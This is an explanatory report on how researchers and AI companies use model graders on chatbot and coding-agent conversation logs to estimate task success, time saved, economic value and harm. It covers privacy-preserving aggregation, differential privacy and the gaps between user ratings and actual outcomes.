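# Inferring task success, time saved and harm from AI conversation logs

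## What a conversation log shows and what it leaves out

A conversation log, or transcript, is the record of what a person typed and what an AI chatbot or coding agent replied in a single session. Large AI providers hold millions of these logs, too many for people to read, so the providers and some outside researchers use language models to estimate from them whether each task succeeded, how long it would have taken without AI, what the work was worth and whether it led to harm. Most of the facts needed to answer those questions are not in the log.

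For example, a café owner pastes a twelve-page supply contract into a chatbot at 10:02 and asks for a summary of the main terms. The model returns a page of text. At 10:06 the owner writes "thanks" and closes the window.

The log of this exchange contains the contract, the request, the summary and the word "thanks", with a timestamp on each message and the name of the model that answered. Some logs also contain tool calls, which record actions the model took beyond writing replies, such as running a program or searching the web. Logs from coding agents have the most detail and can include test results, which a contract summary doesn't have. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, the researchers could look for passing tests and for commits (saved changes to a project's code). They could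 also compare a model's assessment of each session with automatic counts of lines added and deleted.

The café owner's log contains both the contract and the summary, so a careful reader could compare them and catch a wrong date or an invented clause. But the log still doesn't settle whether the summary was right, because an accurate summary can omit the clause the owner needed. Perhaps the owner wanted to know how to leave the contract early and never typed that. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to collect this sort of information. Users attach their purpose, their own account of how things went and a satisfaction rating to a ChatGPT transcript. The researchers argue that the thumbs-up buttons in ordinary chatbots capture satisfaction in the moment but miss what the person was trying to do.

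The log also ends before the owner does anything with the summary. They may have signed the contract because of it, sent it to a lawyer or never looked at it again. Anthropic's researchers face the same limit with code, since they cannot tell whether anyone used it after the session or threw it away. Nor does the log show checking done outside the chat. If the owner spent the next half hour comparing the summary with the contract, the last timestamp would still be 10:06. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which the company's model Claude estimated time savings from chat logs, names this unseen work as the most notable limit of its method. Further attempts at the task may be in a separate log. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a model read its own staff's coding transcripts one at a time, and the model missed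 cases where someone opened a new session to retry what had failed in an earlier one.

The log doesn't show whether, without AI, the owner would have read all twelve pages, paid a lawyer, or signed after a quick skim.

"Thanks" is an imperfect substitute for this missing information. METR instructed its model to treat "thanks" followed by a new topic as a sign of success, along with moving on without complaint. That seems reasonable for coding, where a user who hits a bug will often report it in the same session. But the café owner left before there was time to find anything wrong. METR reports that its model tended to assume success when a user quit without objecting. Ratings can be skewed by who gives them. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, points out that some types of users give feedback more often than others, and that people who do one kind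 of task may be harsher critics than people who do another.

### Four quantities

Success means the user got what they set out to get. For the café owner, that is a correct understanding of whichever terms mattered. The log doesn't show the owner's purpose or whether the summary met it. The owner could probably tell us both, though perhaps only after acting on the summary.

Time saved depends on unaided time, which is how long the task would have taken a person without AI, and aided time, which is how long the person spent on it with AI, including any checking and repair. Researchers usually report either time savings (1 − aided time / unaided time) or speedup (unaided time / aided time). Suppose the owner would have needed 60 minutes to work through the contract alone. If the four minutes in the chat were all of the aided time, the time savings are 93% and the speedup is 15. If the owner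 then spent 26 minutes checking, the aided time is 30 minutes, the time savings are 50% and the speedup is 2. The log would be the same in both cases. Calculating the time saved also requires the unaided time and any aided time spent outside the chat.

Economic value is the difference AI made, measured in money. A conversation log leaves out what the owner would otherwise have paid or lost. Researchers tend to price the task instead. Anthropic multiplied estimated hours by the average wage in a matching occupation, and its later coding study estimated what the same work would cost on a freelance marketplace. If a lawyer would have charged $300 to review the contract, $300 is a fair price for the review, but the owner saved that money only if they would otherwise have hired the lawyer.

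Harm is damage to the user or someone else caused by the conversation. Suppose an AI's summary of a contract omitted an automatic renewal clause, and the café that signed it is now bound for another year. The log doesn't show whether this loss occurred, or whether it would have occurred without the AI, since an owner who only skimmed the contract might have missed the clause too. A log can contain bad advice or a dangerous request, which are reasons to worry about harm, but some of these will not lead to any.

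### Two outcomes for the same task

Time saved, value and harm all depend on a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Success, as defined above, doesn't depend on this comparison, but whether AI caused the owner's success does.

In the standard notation for this comparison, Y is the outcome of interest, such as minutes spent, money lost, or a score of 1 if the owner understood the termination clause and 0 if not. Y(with AI) is the outcome when the owner uses the chatbot, and Y(without AI) is the outcome for the same owner and contract when the chatbot is unavailable. The effect of AI on this task is Y(with AI) minus Y(without AI). For minutes, in the version with checking, that is 30 − 60 = −30, so AI saved half an hour.

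Only one of the two outcomes happens. The owner used the chatbot, so Y(without AI) is hypothetical. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it applies to any single case, whatever the treatment. Logs add a second problem because they record only part of the outcome that did happen.

| Outcome for the café owner | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the chat | 4, in the log | 0 by definition |
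| Minutes reading or checking elsewhere | 26, not in the log | 60, hypothetical |
| Understood the termination clause | Happened or not, not in the log | Hypothetical |
| Lost money over the contract | Happened or not, not in the log | Hypothetical |

Someone could fill in most of the "with AI" column by phoning the owner a month later, but the owner could only guess at the other column. An experiment avoids this problem for groups of people by randomly giving some of them AI access and comparing averages (randomized trials come later in the report). With logs alone, researchers usually have a model guess the unaided time. Epoch AI, a research group that has studied engineers' use of coding agents, says it had no comparison with engineers working unaided, so it relied on estimates from models, which it calls noisy.

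Epoch AI points out that without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different. So the alternative to using AI may not be the same task done more slowly. If the café owner would otherwise have skimmed the contract for five minutes and signed it, the 30 minutes spent with AI were 25 minutes longer, not a saving. AI may still have been worth using, because the owner now understands the contract. But anyone who assumed the owner would have spent an hour reading carefully would estimate a time saving that never happened.

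### Terms for the rest of the report

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, including for whom and compared with what. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state it precisely, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. "Time saved by AI" is too vague. A precise version is "average minutes saved among café owners who used this chatbot to summarise a supply contract last month, compared with reading the contract themselves". Changing the comparison can change the answer. Anthropic told Claude to estimate the hours that "a competent professional" with all the relevant context would need, while METR specified an experienced software engineer. If a café owner would need an hour to read the contract alone and takes 30 minutes with the chatbot, the chatbot halves the owner's time. But a contract lawyer might finish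 in 15 minutes, and by that comparison the owner has lost time.

A proxy is something observable used in place of what we want to measure. The "thanks" is a proxy for success, and the gap between 10:02 and 10:06 is a proxy for the time the task took with the AI's help.

Ground truth is an independent record of what happened that can be used to check an estimate. For the café owner, it might be a note of the minutes spent on the contract that day, or a lawyer's reading of the same pages to check the summary's accuracy. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

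A model grader is a language model that reads a log, following a written prompt, and assigns it a label or a number, such as "succeeded" for the café owner's chat or "1 hour" for the unaided time. For its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in the sample, inside a system meant to protect users' privacy. The study's success figures are Claude's assessments of whether Claude completed the task.

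A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases observed are not a random sample of the cases of interest. The café owner pasted in this contract partly because it looked like something a chatbot could handle. A handwritten agreement or a confidential settlement might never have reached the log. Anthropic acknowledges that its Economic Index has the same bias, because users bring the tasks they are more confident will work.

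A missing outcome is a result that happened but is not in the log, such as whether the renewal clause that the summary omitted later caused the owner trouble. Missing outcomes would distort conclusions less if they were missing at random, but they probably are not. An owner who discovers the omission may return to the same chat to complain, while owners who never discover it, or whose summaries were fine, say nothing.

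### Where the estimates go

Larger claims rely on these numbers. Anthropic used its estimates of time saved per task to project growth in US labour productivity, and estimates of how often conversations lead to harm can inform safety reporting. Logs are also one possible source of evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show this and that direct evidence from inside the companies is needed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing, among other figures, how much of AI research and development AI performs. In an update on its productivity experiments, METR (2026) describes the effect of AI tools on developers' productivity as an important input to the acceleration of AI research, and lists transcripts among the data that could help measure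 that effect. Outsiders may struggle to check such claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

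## How companies analyse private conversations in aggregate

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their finances and their employers' plans, so AI companies restrict who may read the logs. A company can still study the logs by having a model read each conversation and then releasing only totals. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it does this. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the first version of its system, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

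### From conversations to totals

The system starts with a random sample, which analysts can draw in two ways. They can sample conversations, which gives a two-message chat and a two-hundred-message chat the same chance of selection. Or they can sample Claude's replies and keep the conversation each reply came from, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations to find the most common tasks and replies to compare languages. So a "share of conversations" can differ between two analyses of the same week just because the analysts sampled differently.

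Claude then answers a fixed list of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each conversation. Some are open, such as what the user asked for overall. Others require a choice or a number, such as whether the task succeeded or how long it would take without AI. Ordinary code can compute a few, such as the number of messages. Under the 2024 prompt, Claude had to answer open questions in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For the café owner who pasted in a supply contract, the answer might be "The user asked for a summary of the main terms of a contract."

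The system can count choices and average numbers directly. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the fourth Economic Index lists task success and unaided time among the facets with such answers. The system has to group open answers before counting them, because two people rarely phrase a request the same way.

To do that, a separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups, where the analyst picks k. It looks for k centre points that make this sum as small as possible:

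Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of answer i and c(xᵢ) is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm assigns every answer to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the answers assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The number of centres, k, can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the values they used, because someone planning coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much activity they could carry out without it showing up as a separate group.

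Next, a more capable Claude model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each group, or cluster. In 2024 it was given 50 short answers from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that it could describe what set the cluster apart. It was given only these answers, not the conversations. The café owner's chat might be under a title such as "Summarise and explain commercial contracts". Claude also sorts the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen headings instead of thousands.

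The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model scores each remaining description for privacy, from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and removes descriptions that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, this model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the short answers and none of the cluster descriptions. Those rates depend on the model's judgment, although it was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples that the researchers prepared.

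Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024, so large-scale analysis is affordable. The output is a set of titles, descriptions, counts and averages. Anthropic states on its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its employees cannot access raw conversations when they use the system for research. A separate version for enforcing the company's usage rules can link results back to accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

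### What aggregation leaves out

In its Economic Index, Anthropic analyses an occupational task only if at least 15 conversations in the sample involve it. For the fourth edition, it also required at least 200 conversations for each country and 100 for each region within a country. Anthropic uses the label "not_classified" both for data it filtered for privacy and for conversations the model could not classify, so readers of the public files can't tell the two apart.

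These cut-offs can change the findings. Most tasks are rare, so a larger sample brings many more of them above a fixed minimum. In January 2026 Anthropic expanded its sample from 100,000 conversations to one million. It had earlier estimated that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations in the larger sample would have raised the estimate to about 5 points, only because more tasks qualified. The company instead required a task to make up at least 0.02% of the sample, a threshold it chose because it reproduced the earlier result. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore not evidence that 1.8 is closer to the truth than 5.

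A minimum size doesn't always hide small counts, because readers can sometimes work them out from the other figures. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must be high. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy breach unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

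Rare events are a bigger problem for anyone studying harm. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system will miss a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

Clustering loses information even about common tasks. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, cover more than one topic. If the café owner had also asked for a soup recipe in the same chat, either the contract or the soup would probably have been missing from the results. Cluster boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. Small differences in how Claude words its answers can split one topic across several clusters, and a second run on the same conversations will produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters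 for seeing what each category contains.

Following people over time is harder still. The studies Anthropic has run for outside researchers each used a separate random sample, so nobody can trace a user from one study to the next. If the café owner came back in March to complain about a renewal clause, nobody could link that chat to the summary in January. Anthropic would have to reconsider its privacy assumptions before supporting research that tracks users over time.

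Anthropic can, however, link sessions by the same person. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), it matched survey answers from about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions, using methods it describes as privacy-preserving. The sessions ran only from mid-May to early June, which is too short a period to see most consequences of a signed contract. But the survey let researchers combine what people did with what they said about their work, which isn't possible with conversation logs alone.

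### The 2024 validation

One of the two tests Tamkin and colleagues ran on the original system was manual. Reviewers read 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and compared each with Claude's summary. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of what the user had asked for. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

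The other test used invented conversations, so that the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Claude wrote 19,476 of them in 15 languages, on topics from 20 broad categories. The system summarised and clustered these conversations without being told their topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar set of invented conversations about harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers suspect this was partly because Claude had been evasive when writing them.

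Real conversations are probably harder to sort than the test conversations, each of which Claude wrote to fit a topic. Real users switch topics and leave things unsaid. The researchers also gave the system the 20 categories, which it would not have when exploring real data.

More importantly for estimates of success or time saved, these accuracy figures measure only how well Claude identifies topics. Anthropic now warns against citing them in support of facets that judge Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings, because the 2024 study didn't validate such facets. Reviewers in the study did rate how concerning the 200 conversations were, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. That means Claude put the conversations in roughly the same order as the reviewers, but it could still have rated all of them too high. The study didn't test whether Claude could judge if a task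 had succeeded or estimate how long it would have taken a person. A model can correctly identify a chat as being about a supply contract but fail to detect that the summary left out an important clause.

### Outside researchers and questions they could not check

In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that let outsiders use the system. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time external researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people feel while using it. METR studied coding sessions to estimate how much time newer models save.

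Each group wrote its own facets and received totals from about 250,000 conversations in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford used conversations from Claude.ai, and METR used sessions with Claude Code. All the users were on free or individual paid plans, and those using Claude Code had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

The results depend heavily on how researchers word the questions Claude answers about each conversation. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks, looking at new outputs each time. The outside groups couldn't do this, because every new set of outputs would have needed another privacy review. Instead they tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of about one million conversations collected by offering people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Since anyone can read WildChat, the researchers could check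 Claude's answers against the conversations.

But WildChat is a poor match for how people use Claude. It contains more casual and creative use, including many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations.

A question can produce an answer even when the conversation doesn't support one. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, Claude is asked about a user's attitude to running. It might conclude that the user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations and so seem to prefer sitting down. Similarly, asking what went wrong in each conversation will produce a problem for every conversation, including those where nothing went wrong. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option, but warns that cluster descriptions tend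 to overstate problems anyway.

One of Oxford's facets failed in the pilot. Anthropic removed it entirely because the company "strongly suspected" that a misphrased prompt had led to misleading cluster descriptions. It couldn't confirm this without reading the conversations. Staff noticed that something was wrong when they reviewed the outputs, but a badly worded question that produced believable descriptions would be much harder to catch. More testing on WildChat might not help if the problem only appears in the kinds of conversation that WildChat lacks.

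### Testing privacy and guaranteeing it

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from those results. The team had two weeks, the released clusters, a description of the privacy risks Anthropic wanted to prevent, and $1,000 in Claude credit. It could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

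Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since the link didn't reveal who was using the project. But it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which should improve privacy and will remove more of the rare tasks from the results.

The audit is reassuring about the attacks the team tried, but it can't rule out that others would work. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio. They argue that Clio's layers of protection are insufficient without a formal guarantee, and that the audit assumed too weak an adversary.

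Differential privacy provides a formal guarantee by adding random noise to the calculations. Suppose x is a set of conversations and x′ is the same set with one conversation added or removed. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Any published result must be nearly as likely without the café owner's conversation as with it. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Including the conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and about 148 times as likely at ε = 5. These figures ignore δ, a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows about the owner.

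In *Urania*, a Google study, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system similar to Clio that satisfies this definition. It adds noise when choosing the cluster centres and when counting the conversations in each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. The system then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of around 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the cluster's description. Since that model isn't given any conversations or summaries of them, it can't leak anything beyond what the noisy keywords already reveal.

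At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise shifts each keyword count by about five on average. That makes little difference to a keyword that appears in 500 conversations, but it could obscure one that appears in only six.

They ran the system on a public dataset of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in their results. The table gives the total ε across all stages, including the creation of the keyword list.

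| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No guarantee | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The loss of accuracy is severe. At the strictest privacy setting, the system produced about 300 clusters, compared with 3,700 at the loosest, and lost nearly all the topics. The loosest setting kept most of them, but its privacy guarantee is weak: with ε = 17, a single conversation could in theory make a result 24 million times as likely. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering method, so a better one might improve the trade-off. Larger datasets should also help, because the noise needed to hide one conversation doesn't grow with the number of conversations.

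The guarantee covers the worst case, and actual leakage may be far smaller. The researchers ran both systems repeatedly on 100 invented conversations, included a sensitive one in half of the runs, and tried to tell from the summaries whether it was there. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version. The noise seems to have helped, but neither system leaked much in this test, and a more determined attacker might do better against both.

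A model comparing summaries from the two systems rated Urania's better 62% to 70% of the time. This result deserves little weight, given how the summaries appear on close reading.

For a chat in which the user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system gave the title "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When the model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

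Urania's guarantee also covers single conversations, not people, so someone who discussed the same illness in 30 chats would have weaker protection than someone who mentioned it once. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, points out that most work of this kind handles one attribute at a time. This makes it harder to study how success or time saved varies by task. Google has nonetheless used Urania in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), which applies it to prompts from people generating and editing images.

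Differential privacy protects users by adding noise to totals, but it doesn't correct a model's mistakes, such as Claude wrongly labelling a task as successful.

### Who controls the data

The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot chose their own research questions, and their contracts let them publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, confidential business information and research accuracy. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of its methods, but the groups kept control of their conclusions. Anthropic also published the outputs the groups received, so other researchers can check the analysis or use the data for other purposes.

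Anthropic still controlled every step before the researchers saw those outputs. It picked partners it already knew and trusted, drew the samples, left out business customers and ran its own model on the conversations. Its staff then reviewed every cluster and made the final decision on what to share. They redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of clusters in each study, not counting the withdrawn Oxford facet, and told the researchers why. Anthropic says that the redactions for misuse covered only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, and that it shared most of the studies' other findings on misuse.

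Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for how it drew the sample and what it removed. Nothing here suggests that it hid unwelcome results, and the small number of redactions limits how much it could have hidden. Outsiders also can't check Claude's labels against the conversations, so an independent study could miss an error that makes Claude look more useful than it is. If a few outside reviewers had secure access to a small set of conversations, with the users' consent, they could measure such errors while the rest of the logs stayed private.

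## What it means for a conversation to succeed

The café owner wanted to understand the terms that mattered. A model grader might check only whether the chatbot produced a summary, and a thumbs-up would show only that the owner liked it. Researchers use the word "success" for at least five different things:

1. Completion: the model produced what the user asked for.
2. Correctness: the output was right.
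3. Satisfaction: the user was happy with it.
4. Use: someone did something with the output.
5. The wider goal: the output helped the user get what they were really after.

These often go together, but any two of them can come apart.

| How two meanings come apart | Example |
|---|---|
| Completed but incorrect | The café owner gets the one-page summary they asked for, with the wrong notice period in it. |
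| Completed but unsatisfying | A manager asks for a blunt rejection letter, gets one, and hates how it sounds. |
| Completed but unused | A model drafts a wedding speech, and the couple call off the wedding. |
| Completed but no help with the goal | The summary covers the main terms, but the owner needed to know how to leave early. |
| Satisfying but incorrect | A student is pleased with an answer that cites the wrong source. |
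| Used but incorrect | A developer releases code with a bug that nobody has noticed. |
| Correct but no help with the goal | An applicant gets an accurate explanation of a visa rule the day after the deadline. |
| Satisfying but unused | Someone loves their new exercise plan and never exercises. |
| Satisfying but no help with the goal | A pupil is happy with the finished homework, learns nothing from it and fails the exam. |
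| Used but no help with the goal | A job seeker sends off the cover letter and never hears back. |

A chatbot can also help without completing the request. If it skips the summary and warns the owner about the renewal clause, it may have helped more than a chatbot that wrote the summary.

The fifth meaning is the definition from the start of this report, that the user got what they set out to get. Like use, it mostly happens outside the log, so researchers look for indirect signs of it or ask people. Completion is the easiest to observe, because the log contains both the request and the output.

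### Asking a model whether the task got done

For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess one million Claude.ai conversations and one million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both samples came from a single week in November 2025. One question, as described in Anthropic's data documentation, was "whether the task was successfully completed". Claude answered yes for 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records.

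This wording is closest to completion, but it leaves Claude to decide what counts as successful. If Claude noticed a wrong date in the café owner's summary, it might answer no, and the label would then reflect correctness too. Anthropic found that a simple success question matched human ratings better than a more complex one. It also tested having Claude reason step by step before answering, and kept that for only three other questions, where it helped substantially.

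The human ratings came from one researcher, who read a small set of Claude.ai transcripts on which users had submitted feedback. For the API, Anthropic used internal and invented data. It describes the resulting labels as directionally accurate, meaning that they should show which tasks succeed more often, even if the percentages are off. On Claude.ai, for instance, Claude judged 78% of requests for help with everyday life successful and 61% of requests for software development, and the difference is more trustworthy than either percentage. The percentages are also out of date, because most of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

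### Why the 67% and the 49% are not comparable

Claude's success rates in chats and in requests sent by a company's software measure different things, so the higher rate in chats doesn't by itself show that Claude does better there. Anthropic suggests, plausibly, that conversation itself may help, because a chat user can clarify the request and correct mistakes.

A Claude.ai record covers a whole conversation, while an API record covers one prompt and one response, because API requests arrive separately with nothing linking them to earlier ones. Suppose someone needs five attempts to get a working spreadsheet formula. On Claude.ai, this counts as one successful conversation, a success rate of 100%. As five API records, the same exchanges would probably count as four failures and one success, a rate of 20%.

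It doesn't take many attempts to produce a gap as large as the one Anthropic found. Imagine that each exchange succeeds 49% of the time, independently of the others, and that a conversation counts as successful if at least one of its exchanges succeeds. The success rate for conversations with two exchanges would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.49)² = 74%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that confuses the model once will often confuse it again. Many follow-up messages also ask for something new. But the calculation shows that counting conversations instead of exchanges could create a gap of this size without any difference in how well Claude performs.

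Some API records also come from the middle of a longer session. When a coding agent is fixing a bug, its fourteenth request might only ask Claude to read a file. The grader must then decide, without most of the context, whether the task was to read the file or to fix the bug. The record also ends with Claude's response, so the grader can't use a user reaction such as "no, it still crashes" as evidence, as it could if a chat continued.

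The tasks also differed. Computer and mathematical work made up 52% of API records and 36% of Claude.ai conversations, while education made up 4% of API records and 16% of conversations. The larger share of coding probably lowers the API success rate but is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even software requests on Claude.ai had a 61% success rate. API tasks were also shorter by Claude's estimate, which, if anything, should have raised their success rate. To find out whether conversation helps, researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without it and compare the final results.

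### Completion and thumbs in Microsoft Copilot

*Working with AI* measured completion and satisfaction separately. The researchers drew two samples of about 100,000 conversations each from those that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. One sample was random, and the other included only conversations in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down at least once.

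To measure completion, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation and summarise the user's task. The model then explained in one sentence whether Copilot had completed the task, and labelled it "complete", "partially complete" or "not complete". The researchers counted only "complete" as success, so a contract summary that covers nine of the ten terms the owner asked about counts the same as a refusal.

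They also sorted the conversations into 332 work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries, from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The correlation between an activity's completion rate and its share of positive ratings was above 0.75, so activities that the grader usually marked as completed were generally also those that users rated highly. Users gave high ratings to writing, editing and researching topics such as health and law, and low ratings to visual design and data analysis.

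The researchers take this correlation as a sign that the grader measures something real, but call it an imperfect proxy for completion. Like any correlation, this one supports the ranking of activities much more than the percentages. The completion rates came from the random sample and the user ratings from the other sample, so the comparison doesn't show how often the two assessments matched for the same conversation. Users may have liked many of the answers graded incomplete and disliked many of those graded complete.

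People don't agree much about completion either. *Working with AI* cites a check by Hicke and Tomlinson, who had people label public WildChat conversations using the same categories. Their agreement with each other was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The grader's agreement with them was similarly low. Some of this may be carelessness, but I suspect "completed" means different things to different readers, especially when the user never says what the output is for.

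Counting completion changes some of the study's conclusions. Based on usage alone, graphic designers and animators rank in the top 3% of occupations for how applicable AI seems to their work. They fall to around the middle once the researchers account for low completion rates in visual design and for how much of each activity Copilot could handle.

### Ratings, follow-ups and what users say happened

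The MonitrLLM pilot makes it possible to compare ratings with users' own accounts of the same conversations. For two weeks, Ojewale and colleagues had 26 college students use ChatGPT as normal and report on conversations they thought worth reflecting on. The team analysed 194 reports. Two researchers read each student's stated purpose and outcome notes, then the transcript, and recorded a failure only if the notes or the rating suggested that the student hadn't met their goal.

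The students rated the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average and gave 80% of them a 4 or a 5. Yet the researchers recorded failures in 45 conversations, or about 23%. Only 6% of conversations, about 12, had a rating of 1 or 2. Even if all of those were failures, at least 33 of the 45 failed conversations had a rating of 3 or higher.

One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 and called the responses "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time", mentioning incorrect citations. The researchers found nothing in the transcript that marked it as a failure. Another student asked for 25 reputable sources, found only four of them useful, and also gave a 4. These ratings may still reflect real satisfaction, since four good sources might be worth having and a student who expects some errors can be satisfied with an answer that contains them. But the ratings would mislead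 anyone who used them to measure correctness.

Ratings carry some information, since conversations without a failure averaged 4.54 and those with one averaged 3.02. Part of that difference comes from the method, because a low rating could lead the researchers to record a failure. The high ratings among the failures are more striking given this bias towards agreement.

Follow-up messages are a weaker guide. Conversations with at least one follow-up failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that long conversations are a sign of difficulty, contrary to the common assumption that they show engagement. On average that seems right, but it doesn't work well as a test of individual conversations. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

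| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least one follow-up | 36 | 83 |
| No follow-up | 9 | 66 |

Treating every follow-up as a failure would catch 36 of the 45 failures, but it would also mislabel 83 of the 149 conversations that went fine. How well follow-ups indicate failure also depends on the task. Students sent follow-ups in 80% of coding conversations, and 32% of those conversations failed. They sent them almost as often when asking for plans and advice (69%), but only 11.5% of those conversations failed. Someone planning a trip may send follow-ups because they have more to ask.

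The pilot is small, and the students chose what to report, so 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. The students also couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed. The researchers found factual errors in only seven conversations and regard that as a minimum.

### Seeing the result

A user may call a task done because they haven't looked closely at the result. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) measures how much a closer look changes the user's rating. It tests computer-use agents, models that operate websites on a user's behalf, on tasks where the benchmark can check whether the agent succeeded. The user first rates the work after seeing only the agent's final reply and the open browser tabs. For tasks that change something on the site, the user rates the work again after seeing the site as the agent left it.

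Across seven agents, users judged 42% to 64% of failed tasks to be done when they saw only the reply and the tabs. After seeing the state of the site, they still judged 21% to 38% to be done. The second set of ratings covers fewer tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the drop is large for every agent.

The benchmark also reports how well the ratings separate successes from failures, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. Users' first ratings scored between 0.55 and 0.73, and their ratings after seeing the site scored between 0.69 and 0.82. An outside judge scored between 0.49 and 0.66, in most cases lower than the users' first ratings.

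The café owner's "thanks" came at the first of these stages, as many of the ratings and thank-yous in conversation logs probably do.

### Evidence of success in coding sessions

Coding sessions can include better evidence, because programs either run or fail. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and used two measures of success.

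For judged success, a model grader classified each whole session by whether the person had succeeded, partially succeeded or failed at what they set out to do, or had no clear goal. A second grader then rated signals of success, such as passing tests, commits, pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared project) and explicit confirmation from the user. Its scale started at no signal, with 1 for a weak signal and 5 for multiple hard signals. A third grader rated signals of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints. A session counted as a verified success only if the first grader classified it as a success and it had at least one hard signal of success.

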